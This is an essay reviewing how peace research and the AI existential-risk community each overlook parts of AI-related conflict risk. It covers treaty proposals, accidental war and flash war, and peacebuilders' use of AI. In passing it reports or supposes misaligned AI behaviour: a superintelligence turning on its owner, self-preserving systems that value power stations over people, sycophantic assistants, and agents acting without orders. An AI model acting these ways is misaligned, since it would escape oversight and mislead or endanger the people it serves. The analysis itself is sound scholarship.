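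Shaw and colleagues saw a "gaping disconnect" between people who fear extinction or loss of control and people who ask whether a terrorist could use AI to build a bomb. They think most of the practical work lies between these two concerns. For instance, AI could help a technically advanced country overcome the last obstacles to building a nuclear weapon, or persuade a nuclear power that it had a brief chance to strike first. They call the first camp "doomerism", a label some people in it will dislike, but the first of the meeting's seven principles is that AI must protect human survival. Other principles include human control over the use of nuclear weapons and a request that AI developers help anticipate risks.

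The principles are not binding, and the meeting dealt only with nuclear and biological dangers, but it gave the two groups a place to talk when older forums were struggling. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals had expired in February, and in May negotiators at the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference deleted every mention of AI from a draft that still failed. Several leading AI companies and some governments have endorsed further meetings. The organisers take Pugwash as their model and plan a second conference for April 2027, with the UN's disarmament research institute as a partner. They want more participants from outside the West, and more from the companies and investors who do not yet think nuclear and biological restraint is their responsibility.

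## What each field overlooks, and attempts to join them

The Asilomar organisers brought the two sides together by keeping to nuclear and biological dangers. A few scholars, working alone or in pairs, have tried to connect much more of the two fields. Their work shows fairly well what each field overlooks, partly because they sometimes overlooked the same things.

### Noah Taylor's agenda

In 2020 Noah Taylor, the peace researcher from Innsbruck, asked a conference of effective altruists to help connect existential risk with peace and conflict studies. Taylor had worked in the field for twelve years, much of that time helping to build relationships between armies, governments and armed groups. The theories he used explained past conflicts and guided work on present ones, but he found very little about the future. He proposed research on four subjects:

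- war between great powers, including whether it could end humanity and what kinds of diplomacy would reduce the danger most
- pandemics, which may make conflicts worse, and which are harder to fight once a war has destroyed clinics and sewers
- climate change, which may feed conflict in a loop that becomes harder and harder to stop
- emerging technologies, namely AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and neurotechnology

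On AI, Taylor mentioned autonomous weapons, an arms race, mass surveillance and the future of work. He left out loss of control, the AI danger that worries effective altruists most. In the published transcript, the audience asks about a new cold war, dictatorship and COVID-19 vaccines, but not about AI.

One of his proposed methods was elicitive conflict mapping, which his colleagues in Innsbruck had developed. A researcher examines one episode of a conflict through four ideas of peace: security, justice, harmony and truth. The researcher also compares how ordinary people, mid-level leaders and top leaders see the episode. During a war, for example, people concentrate so much on security that ties between neighbours break down. A map of the rivalry between the United States and China over AI might show that concern for security is reducing cooperation between scientists. But the method needs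 an actual episode, so it is less useful for studying a disaster that has never happened.

Taylor's other methods suit that problem better. He wanted to read each field's literature with the other's questions in mind, run structured surveys of experts, and use systems analysis to find where an intervention would do the most good.

Taylor also explained why peace workers find it hard to think about such dangers. They like to speak of a "200-year present", in which their work grows out of the last two centuries and affects the next two, but Taylor thought this was more a value than a way of planning. Their funding often runs for a year, and during a war the present can seem like all that matters. He wanted practitioners to have time to think two to fifteen years ahead, which is roughly when many AI researchers expect the decisive events.

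Taylor (2023), in *Existential Risks in Peace and Conflict Studies*, developed the agenda into a book. When a listener at the conference asked about dictatorships that nobody could remove, Taylor admitted that his framework might exclude them. The book adds totalitarianism as a fifth subject. It also discusses how institutions powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe could also serve a tyrant, which is a problem for anyone who wants strong global rules on AI. Taylor ends by calling for a "big peace" that combines peacebuilding with human survival. This fills a gap in the founding papers of both fields, since Galtung's definition of peace doesn't require humanity to survive, and Bostrom's idea of existential risk allows for a humanity that survives but keeps fighting. The phrase is very broad, though. It implies that ceasefire monitors and AI inspectors both matter, but it wouldn't help a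 ministry choose between them.

Taylor hoped the agenda might lead to a large research project or even an institute, but neither seems to have followed. The transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum has no comments. A citation record for *Existential Risks in Peace and Conflict Studies* lists only three works, none newer than the book, and no journal seems to have reviewed it. Citation databases cover books poorly, so this may be an undercount.

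Even researchers with similar interests did not always take up AI. The editorial of Intergenerational Justice Review's *Long-term peacekeeping (II)* (2024) lists causes of war, from the balance of power to economic inequality, and adds that climate change may soon be one. It does not mention AI, although the issue's first article opens with the danger that nuclear weapons could make humanity extinct.

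The agenda's breadth was probably part of the problem. Taylor said he could not master machine learning or biosecurity himself and needed collaborators who had. But specialists in those fields already had well-funded work of their own, and an agenda covering nearly every global danger gave them no obvious place to start.

### Peace as somebody else's problem

*When Peace Becomes an Externality*, a workshop paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, attributes the neglect of peace to the way AI research works. An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, such as the neighbours of a polluting factory. The paper compares AI safety, AI ethics and "AI for peace", and finds that they disagree about where harm comes from. It argues that the dominant approaches leave peace to whoever later applies or regulates the technology, by which time people who care about peace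 have little influence over what researchers build. It proposes making peace a constraint on research from the start.

Suppose a laboratory improves software that follows one person through a crowd on video. A safety researcher checks that it does what its developers intend, and an ethics researcher checks that it works equally well on people of every skin colour. Fixing the problems either of them finds would also make the software more useful in a drone that hunts people.

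However, people could also use the same software to find a lost child, and a rule against every technique with a military use would stop most AI research. The argument works best for decisions that researchers still control, such as whose funding they accept and whether they publish a trained model or only describe it.

Some machine learning researchers are already discussing these decisions. The AI for Peace workshop at the same conference dealt with armies adapting research, possibly "without the researchers' knowledge or consent". Four of its six organisers are also running a workshop of the same name at NeurIPS 2026, another leading conference.

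### A treaty for states and machines

The most ambitious attempt to join the two fields is *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (2022), by Elias Carayannis of George Washington University and John Draper of the Center for Global Nonkilling. They accept Bostrom's account of superintelligence but complain that, although he mentioned war between countries racing to build it, he "did not elaborate" on how a superintelligence might wage war. A state might use one to conquer the world, or the system might try to do so for itself.

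Carayannis and Draper think the first case could lead to the second. Engineers might give a system goals that serve all of humanity, but politicians would want it to serve their own country. Changing its goals hastily could leave the system with contradictory goals, less caution and a reason to distrust people. Once it had learned to fight for its owner, it might turn on that owner. They therefore look for a safeguard outside the system.

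Under their treaty, states would promise not to fight each other by any means, including AI, and take complaints to the UN. The treaty would measure progress by the number of people who die in armed conflicts, and require members to teach about it in schools. It would come into force once 40 states had ratified it. An optional protocol would send civil wars to arbitration by a peace commission. A separate convention, modelled on the one against biological weapons, would ban cyberweapons and any weapon based on artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

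To explain why states would sign the treaty, Carayannis and Draper use a study by the political scientist Giovanni Mantilla, who searched British and American archives for the reasons the two countries joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions. He found that they acted partly out of self-interest, but also wanted to look civilised and worried about world opinion. Carayannis and Draper apply the same reasoning to a superintelligence, which might read the treaty as evidence of what humanity really wants, or might care about its standing among the members. They suggest that researchers look into letting a young superintelligence sign.

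The comparison fails here because governments care about their reputation when they need allies, trade and votes, and a system that could conquer the world would need none of these. It could also have almost any goal, as Carayannis and Draper accept. The system could learn from the treaty what people want, but the treaty would give it no reason to care. The Biological Weapons Convention is also a poor model for the weapons convention, because it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining it.

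Their argument about states is better. Governments that fear each other less have less reason to rush a dangerous project or attack a rival's, so a treaty that lowered tension would help even if no AI system read it. But the UN Charter already forbids aggressive war, and it did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. A new treaty repeating that promise does not solve Fearon's commitment problem, which arises because a country may later gain by breaking its word.

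Draper tried to reach the AI existential risk community in 2020, when he shared an earlier version, *Optimising society to constrain risk of war*, on the forum LessWrong and asked for comments. The published article has had at least a little use in teaching. Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, scheduled a student's presentation of it in *CSSE 490*, a course on the impact of AI.

### Accidental war and superintelligence

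German computer scientists had seen software as a possible cause of catastrophe decades earlier. According to FIfF-Kommunikation (2021), the magazine of a peace group for computer scientists, the group formed in 1984 largely because of plans for automated early-warning systems in Europe. Many experts feared that short warning times and unreliable software could start a nuclear war by accident.

Karl Hans Bläsius, who has worked on AI since 1981 and taught for many years in Trier, still warns about accidental nuclear war. *Unintended Nuclear War* (Bläsius and Siekmann, 2021) appeared in a German AI journal to honour the treaty banning nuclear weapons as it came into force. In February 2026 Bläsius published *Künstliche Intelligenz und Krieg* (Artificial Intelligence and War), which covers the danger of superintelligence as well as accidental war. Marischka (2026) reviewed it for IMI, an anti-militarist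 group in Tübingen, in *Wahrscheinlichkeiten dauerhaft größer Null*.

The review takes its title, "Probabilities permanently greater than zero", from a central claim of the book. Bläsius writes that an event whose probability stays above zero is certain to happen eventually. This is true if the risk stays constant, but not if it keeps falling fast enough. At a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance that the event has happened reaches 50 per cent after 69 years and 95 per cent after about 300. If the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every ten years, the chance that the event ever happens is only about 14 per cent. A risk that never reaches zero therefore does not make disaster inevitable, but governments have to keep reducing it, since holding it steady only delays the disaster.

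Bläsius also explains that every system that looks for threats involves a trade-off between recall, the share of real threats it finds, and precision, the share of its warnings that are correct. Suppose 50 of the vehicles in a set of satellite images are missile launchers. With a low threshold for issuing a warning, the system might flag 140 vehicles, including 49 launchers, for a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 35 per cent. With a high threshold, it might flag 40 vehicles, including 36 launchers, for a recall of 72 per cent and a precision of 90 per cent. Generals will probably choose the low threshold when they fear a surprise attack, so they will get the most false alarms at those times.

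Bläsius imagines a "flash war" on the internet in which AI systems detect and imitate each other's cyberattacks faster than people can step in. Unlike missiles, which run out, these attacks can be repeated any number of times. He calls forecasts of superintelligence vague and uncertain, and concludes only that superintelligence, and an extinction to which it contributes, are not impossible. His main worry is that every step towards superintelligence brings advantages, so nobody has a reason to stop, and that the current arms build-up in Europe and elsewhere makes stopping even less likely.

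Bläsius doubts that arms control can help, because anyone can copy software, encrypt it and send it abroad. This is a good argument about finished programs, but it is weaker against limits on training the largest models, which requires big data centres that are hard to hide.

Marischka admires the book's clarity and its reminder of how close the Cold War came to accidental nuclear war. He also takes superintelligence seriously, and says that supporters of AI used to call it a fantasy and dismiss critics by accusing them of believing in it. He objects on political grounds that the book says little about AI's energy use or the power of technology companies, and that it mostly cites older men of high military or academic rank, with hardly any feminist research or voices from social movements.

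In a second article from June 2026, Marischka gives "loss of control" a different meaning. The laws of war require an army to weigh the likely civilian harm of each attack against its military value. Officers who study every target may notice that the bombing no longer serves any purpose. Marischka suspects that software that produces hundreds of targets a day removes this check, so destruction continues for its own sake. He calls this "strategic loss of control" and points to Gaza, where Israel hit 3,600 targets in the first six days of the war and more than 8,000 in the next three weeks. The numbers alone do not prove that software caused the heavy bombing, since a government can also choose to bomb heavily. An alignment researcher who checked whether the system obeyed its operators would not detect this kind of loss of control.

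### AI as a tool for peacebuilders

Other peace scholars are mostly interested in how AI can help them. Giovanardi argues that AI's potential to support peace has received less systematic study than its use as a weapon, and several organisations are now trying to change that.

In an issue of the University of Notre Dame's Peace Policy, Lisa Schirch describes some of this work. Julie Hawke, who draws on projects by the organisation Build Up, says AI can find patterns in ceasefire reports that people would miss, and can summarise more public comments than any team could read. Hawke wants "AI in the loop" instead of "humans in the loop", so that people run a peace process and use AI for particular tasks. According to *AI can predict war. But will we act in time?*, a platform called Remesh has helped Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders find shared values.

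Software that monitors a ceasefire needs a threshold, as early-warning systems do, and either side could use a false report of a violation as an excuse to resume fighting.

Schirch writes that a world without AI would probably be better, but she thinks peacebuilders must learn to use AI and help decide how to govern it. Another contributor, Lena Slachmuijlder, worries that AI assistants comfort and agree with people so readily that people may lose practice in dealing with anyone who disagrees. *AI Risks for Sustainable Peace*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, starts from Galtung and argues that lasting peace depends on the quality of people's relationships, so on its account this would be a serious loss.

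Alignment researchers have ways to test models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Peacebuilders need those tests because a sycophantic model that summarised thousands of public comments for one party to a negotiation might overstate public support for that party. The two fields could work on this together without agreeing about extinction risk. There are few signs that they have, though one contributor to the Belfer Center (2026) report on AI in conflict resolution had led workshops for Harvard's AI safety student team.

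Peacebuilders can also miss what would worry an alignment researcher. *AI: Hope or Hazard for Peace?*, a newsletter on technology and social cohesion, mentions that Albania appointed an AI system as "minister" for public procurement. It notes that the appointment met with some skepticism, but also presents the appointment as a sign that trust in AI could strengthen government. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment would see a small example of people handing power to AI.

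### What peace research misses

The complaint that peace research came late to civilian AI is true of arms control specialists, as SIPRI's own report on the subject largely concedes, but only partly true of peacebuilders. The systems that rank and remove social media posts are civilian AI, and Mohammad Rifat, who writes about Bangladesh in Peace Policy, has spent a decade on AI ethics, online safety and relations between communities. Peacebuilders did come late to general-purpose models and to the idea of regulating them. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) wrote that much of the peacebuilding community had "reflexively" stressed how to use technology for peace without fully considering how to limit its harm.

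Peace researchers have less of a defence on the speed of AI progress, where the criticism is fair. Few have argued that progress will be slow, but most haven't considered what would follow if it were fast. Schirch's introduction describes a chatbot as a program that ranks information and predicts an answer. It doesn't mention agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, which companies were already selling. Marischka is an exception. He dislikes the AI companies intensely but takes their technical reports seriously. Within months of Bläsius's book, he cited Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that a cyber flash war was within reach, and drew attention to the company's account of AI that helps to build its successors.

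Peace researchers also seldom treat AI systems as actors, and those who do have sometimes weakened their own case. *The Declaration of Digital Peace* (2026), a manifesto from TRANSCEND, the peace network Galtung founded, argues that advanced AI must favour peace because a nuclear war would destroy the power supply and chips it runs on. Alignment researchers find the same premise frightening, because a system that tries to survive has a reason to protect power stations but not necessarily people.

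Calling AI a tool has the advantage of keeping responsibility with the people who use it, but the incidents of 2026 showed that agents can do things nobody ordered. Peace researchers already face a similar problem when they study militias that governments arm but do not fully control. They can hold a government responsible and still ask what its militia will do next. They could study AI agents the same way without deciding whether a machine has interests of its own.

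### What the AI existential risk community misses

By 2026 the AI existential risk community no longer neglected war. Carayannis and Draper had some grounds for their complaint about Bostrom, and Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, also found that researchers on global catastrophes had paid limited attention to military AI. Their own chapter helped to fill that gap. They judged that swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon, because existing weapons of mass destruction can achieve the same effect more cheaply. They worried more about AI in and around nuclear forces.

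The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the Future of Life Institute later spent 18 months working on how AI affects nuclear, biological, cyber and military dangers. The FAS writer who describes the project comes from nuclear non-proliferation and says it changed their view of existential risk, which had centred on nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers, a magazine from the AI safety side, has a *Peace & Security* section with articles on the norms of war and on whether countries can stay neutral in the AI race. The peace scholar Peter Quaranto, also writing in Peace Policy, suggests that governments consider "deterrence and non-proliferation measures" proposed by technology leaders, probably meaning the strategy by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.

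The AI existential risk community still gives war less attention than loss of control. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, lists AI-enabled warfare as one of three ways AI could lead to a global catastrophe, but says that loss of control is the most discussed and the most directly linked to extinction. When the community does write about war, it focuses on a clash between the United States and China and rarely discusses civil wars like the one in Sudan, which are most of what peace researchers study.

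The charge that the AI existential risk community neglects poorer countries is mostly right, but the evidence is thin. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports that countries with more than half of the world's people had only 10 per cent of leading AI researchers, judging by papers at one conference in 2019. That figure covers AI research in general, and existential risk research may be no worse. The same paper uses a survey of researchers at IFSH in Hamburg on how AI will affect the international order, so some AI researchers do read German peace research.

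The best counterexample is the first *International AI Safety Report*, which had a section on the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries. People in the community can also argue that preventing extinction helps the poor as much as the rich, because extinction would kill everyone. But a ban on dangerous AI would burden some countries more than others, and people in Dhaka or Nairobi have had little say in proposals for one. Peace research is hardly a model, since its best-known institutes are in some of the richest countries, but its peacebuilding wing does work with people in Syria and Bangladesh.

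The largest gap in the AI existential risk community's knowledge is how hostile parties make an agreement work in practice. The community does practise some diplomacy. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring Chinese and Western scientists together, are what mediators call Track 2, talks between people who do not represent their governments. In 2020, Taylor had recommended building such contacts between the United States and China. But papers on a pause or a treaty mostly discuss how to detect cheating, with much less on what to do in the days after somebody seems to have cheated.

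Suppose the United States and China agreed to stop training very large models for six months, and a satellite then showed a Chinese data centre using far more power than usual. The data centre might be breaking the agreement or just serving more customers. Many ceasefires have a joint commission in which officers from both sides examine such incidents before their leaders have to respond in public. The commission also needs rules for breaches that local commanders commit without orders. A company that ignored its government would raise the same problem. These arrangements often fail. After 2014, international monitors recorded hundreds of thousands of ceasefire violations in eastern Ukraine and could not stop them. People who have worked on such missions know which rules held up.

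Taylor also discussed "spoilers", the mediators' term for people who wreck a peace process. Many practitioners think a spoiler is usually someone the negotiators left out or ignored, though Taylor added that some do profit from war, for example by selling weapons. Proposals for limiting AI usually treat a country or company that refuses to join as an enforcement problem. A mediator would first find out what it had asked for and whether anyone had invited it to the talks.
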